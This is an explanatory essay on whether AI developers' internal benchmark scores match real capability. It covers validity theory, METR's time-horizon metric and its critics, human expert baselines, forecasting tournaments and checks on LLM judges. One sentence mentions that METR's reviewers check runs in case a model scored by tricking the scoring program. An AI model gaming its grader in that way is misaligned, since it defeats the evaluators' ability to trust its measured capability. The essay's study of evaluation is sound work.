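# Do AI developers' internal test scores match real capability? Checking them against human experts and real use

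## What does it mean for a developer's test score to track real capability?

An internal evaluation is a test that an AI developer runs on its own model. The test may be a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many companies report results on, or a private set of tasks that the developer writes itself. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of coding problems the model solved, and people inside and outside the company read it as a measure of what the model can do. Psychologists have argued for most of a century about when people can justifiably read a score that way. An examiner who gives a child an intelligence test is in much the same position as an AI developer, because both see answers and want to know about an ability.

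### What the scores decide

Developers rely on test scores well before they have a product. Training a large model costs too much to repeat for every option, so a developer choosing between two sets of training data will often train a small model on each and compare their benchmark scores. The large model is then trained on the data that scored higher. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) call such small-scale experiments ubiquitous in *Signal and Noise*. Later, published scores help customers pick a model. Scores can also have legal consequences. The Stanford researcher Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model carries systemic risk, and models with that label face heavier obligations.

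The most consequential use of test scores is in safety policy. Many developers have committed in writing to stricter precautions once a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists nine companies with such thresholds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release it. This rule first took effect in August 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cyberattack after preliminary evaluations of its unreleased model Astra, and that it slowed development until it had the right safeguards. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed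 the model over the threshold on 1 September. The company released it two days later with protections it had strengthened because of that finding, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

One way for a model to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold is to find and develop, with no human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI cannot test this on live critical systems, so it runs the tests it can and infers the rest, and its conclusion depends on how good that inference is. "Cannot rule out" is also a much weaker conclusion than "meets", and the company needed several more weeks of evidence to get from one to the other.

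More internal testing is not enough to show whether a score tracks real capability, because a second test that the same team builds in the same way may share the flaws of the first. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which systems with good scores disappointed in use. One is the Epic sepsis model, which hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. The sepsis model is not a chatbot, and the two researchers picked their 28 cases to illustrate a problem, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. But the sepsis case does show that a strong internal result can be badly misleading, and it took the outcomes of actual patients to reveal the model's poor performance.

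An external criterion is an outcome that someone measures outside the test and compares with the score. It might be an expert's verdict on the model's work, the change in how fast people finish a job when they have the model, or the rate of some failure among real users. For code, it might be whether a project's maintainers would accept a patch that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. A human baseline (the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks) gives another point of comparison. Developers accept the need for outside checks, at least in principle. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots.

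### One score, two claims

Suppose an AI system answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask which claims that 75% score supports. One possible claim is that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another is that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

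The textbook claim is modest, and anyone can check it by running the book's questions. There is reason to doubt it, because the paper supports it by saying that Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra, which seems overstated for a school contest. The claim about expert reasoning is harder to check. Human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and contest problems reveal little about any of these. "Mathematical reasoning" is also a construct, an ability that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from scores. "Coding skill" and "cyber capability" are constructs too.

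So the same 75% supports the narrow claim fairly well and the broad claim badly. Validity is the word for how far the evidence supports a particular claim drawn from a score, and it makes little sense to call a test valid without naming the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence a claim may need into several kinds, which the Olympiad case can illustrate:

| Kind of validity | General question | For the Olympiad score |
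|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test items cover what the claim is about? | Do 20 contest problems cover the branches of mathematics in the claim? |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with an independent measure that people already trust? | Do systems with higher Olympiad scores also do better on university exams? |
| Predictive (a form of criterion validity) | Does the score forecast a later outcome outside the test? | Does it forecast how many of the system's proofs mathematicians will accept next year? |
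| Construct | Does the test measure the whole of the intended ability and nothing else? | Does success come from reasoning, or from memory of similar problems? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the system still succeed when the format of the problems changes? |

They add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the test, such as whether competition for Olympiad scores draws research away from other kinds of reasoning.

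Which kind of validity matters most depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was measured. The main example Salaudeen and colleagues use is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by specialists. Reuel notes that Anthropic's launch table for its model Claude Opus 4.5 listed a score of 87% on GPQA under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. If the claim is only that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, the test measures that directly, and it remains to check whether the questions cover the subjects and whether the result holds for other such questions. A claim about scientific questions in general also needs criterion validity, such as a correlation with real graduate exams, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of that sort in the paper that introduced GPQA. A claim about general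 reasoning would require separating reasoning from specialist knowledge and memorised facts. The analysis uses only the evidence in that original paper, so later studies could have filled some of the gaps, but the heading in the launch table was still much broader than what the questions test.

### Where the ideas come from

This vocabulary dates from the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, noted that a block-manipulation test can predict job performance even if the employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks. For that use, a correlation between test scores and job performance is enough to validate the test. Interpreting the score as a measure of some trait requires more evidence. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough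 to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. The psychologist then needs evidence that fits the first interpretation and not the second, such as a correlation with an established anxiety scale and no correlation with the students' career aims.

Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that links a construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things we can observe. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and this pattern should be partly specific to mathematics rather than equally strong across all other tests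 (discriminant validity). If all scores move together regardless of subject, we can't tell from them which ability a maths benchmark has measured.

Forty years after Cronbach and Meehl, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined content and criterion evidence into one broad concept of construct validity and named two ways a test can go wrong. The test can leave out part of the ability, which Messick called construct underrepresentation, or something other than the ability can raise or lower the score, which is construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a poor reader gets an unfairly low mark on a history test full of long passages, while a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test gets an unfairly high one. Similarly, an AI model may lose a mark for putting a correct answer in the wrong format, or gain one because the question was in its training data.

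Researchers still disagree about how much theory a useful test needs. Salaudeen and colleagues resist Messick's merger. They argue that if Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts textbook accuracy, people may use it for that purpose even while they debate what construct lies behind it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) takes the more demanding view. There is a good case for the practical view, since by Salaudeen and colleagues' own account nobody has yet written down an explicit network for AI abilities. But as Cronbach and Meehl saw in 1955, a correlation alone covers only the situations in which someone has measured it. Every new model is a new situation, so a developer needs some idea of why the correlation holds in order to make predictions about that model.

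An external criterion, such as an expert's judgment, can be faulty too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with that psychiatrist, the test isn't obviously wrong. They also note that people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot, and later came to trust the thermometer over their own sense of touch. A disagreement between a score and an expert is therefore a reason to investigate both.

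### Level, rank and trend

Before comparing a score with anything outside the test, one has to check the test's reliability, the degree to which it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. Heineman and colleagues looked at the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies from late in training) of models with a billion parameters, and found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. If two datasets produce models one point apart on that benchmark, the gap may be noise. The researchers divided the spread of scores between different models by the variation within a single model. The resulting signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked datasets in the same order as large ones, while neither measure alone predicted this agreement well.

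A reliable score can then match reality in three respects. Agreement in level means that the number itself is right, so that a model with 60% on the test succeeds about 60% of the time outside it. Agreement in rank means that the model with the higher score is the better model. Agreement in trend means that scores rise as fast as the ability does. It is easy to find one of these and assume the others. Suppose a developer releases four models in turn, scores each on internal coding tasks, and later asks experts to judge a random sample of the code that each model wrote for customers. The figures are invented:

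| Model, in order of release | Internal test score | Code that experts accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 36% |
| C | 75% | 40% |
| D | 85% | 42% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order, with D first and A last, so a customer who buys the top scorer buys the best model. But the level of the score is too high for every model, and the error grows from 10 points for A to 43 for D. The trend is also wrong, since the score rises 45 points from A to D while acceptance rises 12. A developer looking only at the left-hand column would think ability had more than doubled, when the share of acceptable code has gone up by two fifths.

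The correlation between the two columns is 0.997. A correlation coefficient, the usual summary of criterion validity, cannot detect this kind of failure because it measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, not where the line sits or, apart from its direction, how steep it is. In this example, acceptance rises by about 0.27 points for each point of test score. A developer who had all four pairs of numbers could use the line to calibrate the score, which means working out what value of the external criterion a given score corresponds to. From a score of 85%, the developer would then predict that experts will accept about 42%. But this calibration requires the right-hand column, which internal testing cannot supply, and it works for a fifth model only if that model falls on the same line.

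A test can also get the trend in capability right but the level wrong, for example if it overstates every model's capability by exactly 20 points.

Different decisions need different kinds of agreement between test scores and real capability. Rank is enough to choose between two candidate models. A capability threshold requires agreement on level, at least near the threshold. OpenAI could not have determined whether Astra was Critical just from knowing that it was better at hacking than every earlier OpenAI model. Claims about the pace of progress depend on trend, which training can distort. Cronbach and Meehl borrowed a way to check for this from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test still measures intellectual functioning if their schoolwork improves too, but was a poor measure if only the scores rise. Similarly, when a developer's training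 methods happen to suit its own tests, the question is whether real capability rises with the scores.

Heineman and colleagues treat the ranking of scores and their level separately. Their "decision accuracy" is the share of dataset pairs that rank in the same order for small and large models, and their "prediction error" is the relative difference between a large model's forecast and actual scores. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to have higher decision accuracy, while those with less noise in the large model's scores tended to have lower prediction error (noise and error had a correlation of 0.65). Both measures compare scores on a benchmark with other scores on the same benchmark, so a test of the wrong thing could do well on both.

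### How often test builders check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark developers handle these issues. They searched 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A group of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each article.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. In 12.3% of cases, the builders chose items purely because the data were readily available. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most benchmarks a reader cannot tell from the article whether a one-point lead reflects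 more than chance.

About half of the articles (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. This count is lenient because it includes articles that argued their tasks resemble real work without measuring whether scores predict performance on it. Stricter counts are lower: 35.2% compared their results with other benchmarks of similar abilities, 32.4% with a human baseline, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting, which is the closest of the three to a check against an external criterion.

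Reviewers had to use judgement for some of the answers. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight. The sample also excludes private tests and benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Developers do report many benchmarks of the kind Bean and colleagues reviewed, but nobody has a comparable count for tests that a company writes and keeps private.

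## How do human experts serve as a reference point?

A model's score of 70% on a set of programming tasks means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. The model is behind professional programmers if they solve 95% of the tasks in an afternoon, but ahead of them, at least on those tasks, if they solve 40%. A human baseline provides this comparison, and it can also convert a score into units that people outside the field understand, such as hours of skilled work. The meaning of a baseline depends on practical choices about who is tested, how much money is spent and how the scores are calculated.

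### Building a baseline

Anyone building a human baseline has to decide who counts as an expert. METR, which made the best-known baseline for AI agents (models that use tools to work through tasks in many steps), contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that they have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended a university in the world's top 100. Outperforming these capable contractors doesn't show how a model compares with the world's best security researchers, or with the engineers who wrote the system it is repairing.

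METR typically collects about four human attempts at each task, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Four attempts are enough to distinguish a ten-minute job from a ten-hour one, but one slow person can shift the average substantially. A claim about a single task therefore needs timings from many people, while a claim about a model's results over 200 tasks can be based on a noisy timing for each, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

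Pay and time limits affect how hard people try. Contractors paid by the hour have no reason to hurry, while those paid a flat fee per task have a reason to abandon difficult ones. Under a strict time limit, people fail tasks they would have completed with more time. METR tells its contractors to finish as quickly as they can, which suits a study of how long tasks take but would suit a test of careful judgement poorly.

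People and the model also need to do the same job. METR gives both the same instructions and generally the same tools, and scores their results with the same program. The comparison can still favour one side, because a model's performance depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. If people outperform a poorly equipped model, the result reveals little about the model's ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five models compared, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the same tasks when METR switched harnesses.

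The last step is to reduce the human results to one number. Suppose four programmers attempt a debugging task. Three succeed, in one, two and four hours, and the fourth gives up after six. The best time is one hour, and the ordinary average of the successful times is two hours and twenty minutes. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which here is the cube root of their product, or two hours. This is a sensible choice for quantities that differ by multiples, since one very slow success can't dominate the result, but the figure leaves out the programmer who gave up.

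On tests with right and wrong answers, whether a model is "better than experts" can depend on whether the comparison is with the average expert or with a group of experts working together. If ten experts each answer 60% of the questions correctly, and for 90% of the questions at least one of them is right, a model that scores 75% beats the average expert but may lose to the group.

A reader can judge these choices only if the developer publishes them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, a developer should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them and what resources they had. It should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, and justify its summary figure for the human scores if this is neither the mean nor the measure it used for the model. A developer with no human baseline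 should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. It found that many of the recommended details were reported inconsistently, and a few did not appear in any of the reports.

The problem extends beyond chemistry and biology. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to build a framework for designing, conducting and reporting human baselines, which they turned into a checklist and used to review 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly, even though developers and researchers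 often describe models as "super-human". An audit of published work can't always distinguish a step that researchers skipped from one they didn't report, but either omission leaves readers with much the same difficulty in judging a claim of superhuman performance.

### From expert hours to a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses what AI systems can do in terms of what people can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the metric. Tying an abstract ability score to an outside quantity is an older idea. Nguyen and Fithian point to the Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading.

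METR starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. They range from looking up a fact to training a machine learning model, and a program scores each one. METR then estimates how long each task takes a person, using the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts where it has enough of them. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

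Next, METR runs each AI model six times on every task. It chooses and adjusts the harness beforehand on a separate, smaller set of tasks to avoid tuning the model to the test. Human reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model scored by tricking the scoring program. This produces a long list of successes and failures, each paired with the human time for that task.

METR fits a curve to this list:

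P(success) = logistic(b × (log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the odds of success by the same factor. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

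Take a model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. For a one-hour task, log2 4 − log2 1 = 2, so the probability is logistic(1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is as far above the horizon as the one-hour task is below it, and the sign reverses:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives the horizon at any level of reliability. The logistic function reaches 80% at an input of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 4 hours divided by 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. That is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, the typical ratio Kwa and colleagues found. A steeper curve with b = 1.2 and the same 4-hour horizon at 50% would narrow the gap, putting the 80% horizon at about 1 hour 48 minutes. Two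 models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean that the model can work by itself for four hours. METR says agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and gave varying results on the rest. The chance of success on a particular two-hour job may therefore be far from 50%, and retrying after a failure may not help.

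### Estimates and their uncertainty

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. The estimates below come from the older set of 228 tasks, for which METR last added a model in May 2026. The first five rows are METR's January figures, and the last is the estimate Lee (2026) cites in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

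| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

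The January figures for the newest models are probably somewhat high. METR later found a modelling mistake, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from less than a working day to more than a working week. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results put only a weak upper limit on its horizon. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

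Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. These times are hard to collect because four attempts at a 16-hour task can take up to 64 hours of a professional's time, and failed attempts don't count toward the average. The human baseline therefore consists largely of informed guesses for long tasks, where it is most needed to evaluate the newest models.

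The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228, its horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but acknowledges that they probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measure a slightly different quantity.

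The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much of the uncertainty in METR's time horizons comes from the human task times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's analysis treats each human time as exact, and allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, because a failure suggests the task takes longer than the successful times imply, so a model that solves it gets credit for longer work. If every timing were off by as much as individual people differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

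METR's human baseline is better evidence of how fast AI capability is growing than of its current level. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's time horizon is too long as well, but the growth rate doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

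Nguyen and Fithian question whether each tenfold increase in human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. METR's formula assumes that it does, because it treats difficulty as a linear function of the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. Human time was a good guide to AI difficulty overall, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their curve was also better than METR's approach at predicting results it had not been fitted to. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the chart probably overstates the progress from a few minutes to half an hour relative to later progress.

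### Objections to the time horizon

Critics complain most often about the tasks. The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out much of the work that calls for judgement. No task involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a single mistake.

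METR largely agrees. It says its tasks are much cleaner than real work, that agents did worse on the messier ones, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result rather than only checking whether it passes automatic tests. The later version of the paper also has a more modest title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Witkin's objections still apply to the broad claim, but they don't rule out a narrower one about self-contained technical tasks with clear criteria for success.

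Figures from inside OpenAI give a rough idea of how much the setting matters. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, and 35% of those in the four-to-eight-hour range, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Under METR's formula, those rates give a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Opus 4.6, released eight months earlier, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is loose because the models and the kinds of work differ. The technology writer Ramez Naam draws a stronger conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at around 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes at Google, and calculates that projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41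 times longer, respectively. However, those projections for recent models come from a general capabilities index, and METR had not measured the models' horizons on its tasks.

Some of the gap may come from the people METR timed. Its contractors start out knowing nothing about the project, whereas an engineer who has maintained the same code for three years can sometimes fix in twenty minutes what takes a newcomer most of a day. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be as much as ten times faster. METR concedes that its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take in an ordinary job. It argues that the comparison is fair because the AI agent has no background knowledge either, and that readers should think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. That is a reasonable reply about fairness, but it doesn't help an employer whose alternative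 to the model is an engineer who knows the code.

Witkin also objects that METR's sample of people is very small and biased towards METR's own peers. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, differences between individuals barely affect the doubling time, which partly answers the objection. But those differences could still shift any particular model's horizon by a factor of about two, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to tie a safety rule to a figure such as eight hours.

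In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a different complaint, that success half the time is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. METR answers that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and that it can't measure 99% reliably. The formula helps explain why 99% is hard to measure. For the model with a four-hour horizon and b = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 71 seconds. METR would need many tasks that short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate, because at 99% a model can fail only one task in a hundred.

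METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. So Marcus is right that a 16-hour horizon in software does not imply a 16-hour horizon in other fields.

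### Forecasting as a baseline that renews itself

A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy, and its solutions may end up in a model's training data. Forecasting avoids both problems because the questions are about events that have not happened yet. Nobody can leak the answers, and new questions are always available.

Every four months, the forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI bots with human experts in *FutureEval*. Developers enter bots that forecast a season's questions, and a hand-picked group of professional forecasters answers some of the same ones. Metaculus scores both groups once the outcomes are known. According to *FutureEval spring results*, 173 bots forecast 297 questions in spring 2026, including how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus compared the team with the ten highest-ranked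 bots.

The bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, with an interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. The interval includes zero, so the result doesn't establish that either side was better. It doesn't establish that they were equal either, because a professional lead of nearly five points would also fit the data. In spring 2025 the professionals' lead had been 20 points. A separate benchmark, which compares AI with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), gave a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably drawn level.

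Having people answer the same questions as the bots each season matters as much as having new questions. One season's events may be harder to predict than another's, so a bot's raw score could fall even while the bot improves. This affects the gap between bots and professionals less, because both are predicting the same events. The bots are also compared with a team, which is a more demanding standard than the average individual.

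A developer deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait four months for forecasting questions to resolve. It can test the model on past questions instead, but then it has to make sure that the answers were not in the training data, which is the problem that live questions were supposed to remove. Forecasting is also only one skill, so a model that is excellent at estimating Tesla's deliveries may still be poor at repairing a database.

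### When models pass the experts

Once a model beats the people in a baseline, the comparison supports only the claim that the model is at least as good as that group, on those tasks and under those conditions. It gives little information about how much better the model is. This can be enough for a capability threshold. If a developer's rule depends on whether a model matches a skilled professional, a clear win on a well-made test is a strong reason to apply the rule's precautions, and the size of the win hardly matters. However, the developer can no longer use the test as reassurance.

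A stricter standard of reliability can keep old tasks useful for longer. Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours, at the limit of what METR could measure. Naam puts its 80% horizon at about four hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length. Marcus also concludes that the old tasks leave plenty of room for improvement if the standard is 80% or 95% success. But faulty tasks distort results more under a stricter standard, so someone has to check each failure by hand to find out whether the model or the task was at fault.

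The other option is to look for work in which people are still ahead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tasks in METR's November update that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks like designing an evaluation, experts judge the model's work, so the result depends partly on how far the experts agree.

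The research group Epoch AI changed both the tasks and the human standard. It gave six models real work of its own and compared the results with what it expects of its employees, who know the context that METR's contractors lack. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met that standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of capability.

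## How is an automatic grader checked against expert judgement?

A company that compares dozens of saved copies of a model on thousands of tasks can't send every answer to an expert, so most internal scores come from an automatic grader. For code and mathematics, the grader is often a fixed test, such as a program that compares the answer with a known solution. Nobody can write such a program for open-ended work like medical advice or a business plan, so the grader there is usually another AI model, which researchers call a judge. The judge reads the output alongside a rubric (a set of marking instructions) and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) made the early case for judges, arguing that human ratings are costly and laborious and that rule-based programs work poorly on questions with no reference answer.

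The same experts are also hard to bring back to assess the next model. *EuroExec* (2026) used human evaluators to assess models on executive decisions. It acknowledges that a second group would produce different numbers, and that newer models become steadily harder to include as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

An automatic judge costs less than expert grading, but someone has to check that its verdicts match an expert's. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or adjust them with rules of thumb.

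### Labelling a sample

In the basic check, experts mark a sample of the outputs the automatic grader has marked, without seeing its marks, and researchers compare the two sets. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) did this in *NewsBench* for a benchmark of how well models answer questions about political news. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals first explained how they assess a source, and the team turned their answers into written guidelines. Less senior specialists then used the guidelines to label about 230 items, and the team adjusted the grader's instructions until its marks fitted those labels.

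For the final test, the team gave about 150 new items to experts who had not helped write the guidelines. New items are essential because a judge tuned on 230 examples may fit them for reasons that don't apply to others. The team scored the judge with F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect score is 1. The judge's average F1 was 0.75 for sorting sources into six types and 0.95 for spotting state-controlled media.

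### Agreement, chance and bias

Suppose a judge and a panel of experts have marked the same 200 outputs from one model:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Experts call it bad | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match, here (90 + 70)/200, or 80%. Some of those matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa removes them:

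kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge passes 60% of the outputs and the experts pass 50%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass 30% of the outputs and both would fail 20%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Adjusting for chance agreement matters most when nearly everything gets the same mark. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts rated an automatic judge's explanations for its scores. They agreed on 66% of the explanations, but their ratings were so lopsided that they would have agreed on 61% by chance, giving a kappa of 0.12.

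Cohen's kappa is for two raters who both mark every item. Krippendorff's alpha also works with larger groups, missing marks and graded scales, where confusing a 1 with a 5 is worse than confusing a 4 with a 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is negative when raters disagree more than expected by chance. For the 200 outputs above, alpha is also about 0.60. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed, and this judge would fall below both. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban picked the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

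Even a good kappa doesn't show whether a judge wrongly passes more outputs than it wrongly fails. The judge in the table passes 60% of the outputs, while the experts pass 50%. A second judge might wrongly fail 20 good outputs and wrongly pass 20 bad ones, and a third might wrongly pass 40 bad outputs and make no other mistakes. All three judges have 80% agreement with the experts and a kappa of 0.60, but their pass rates are 60%, 50% and 70%. A developer who knew only the agreement statistics couldn't tell which judge's pass rate matched the experts'.

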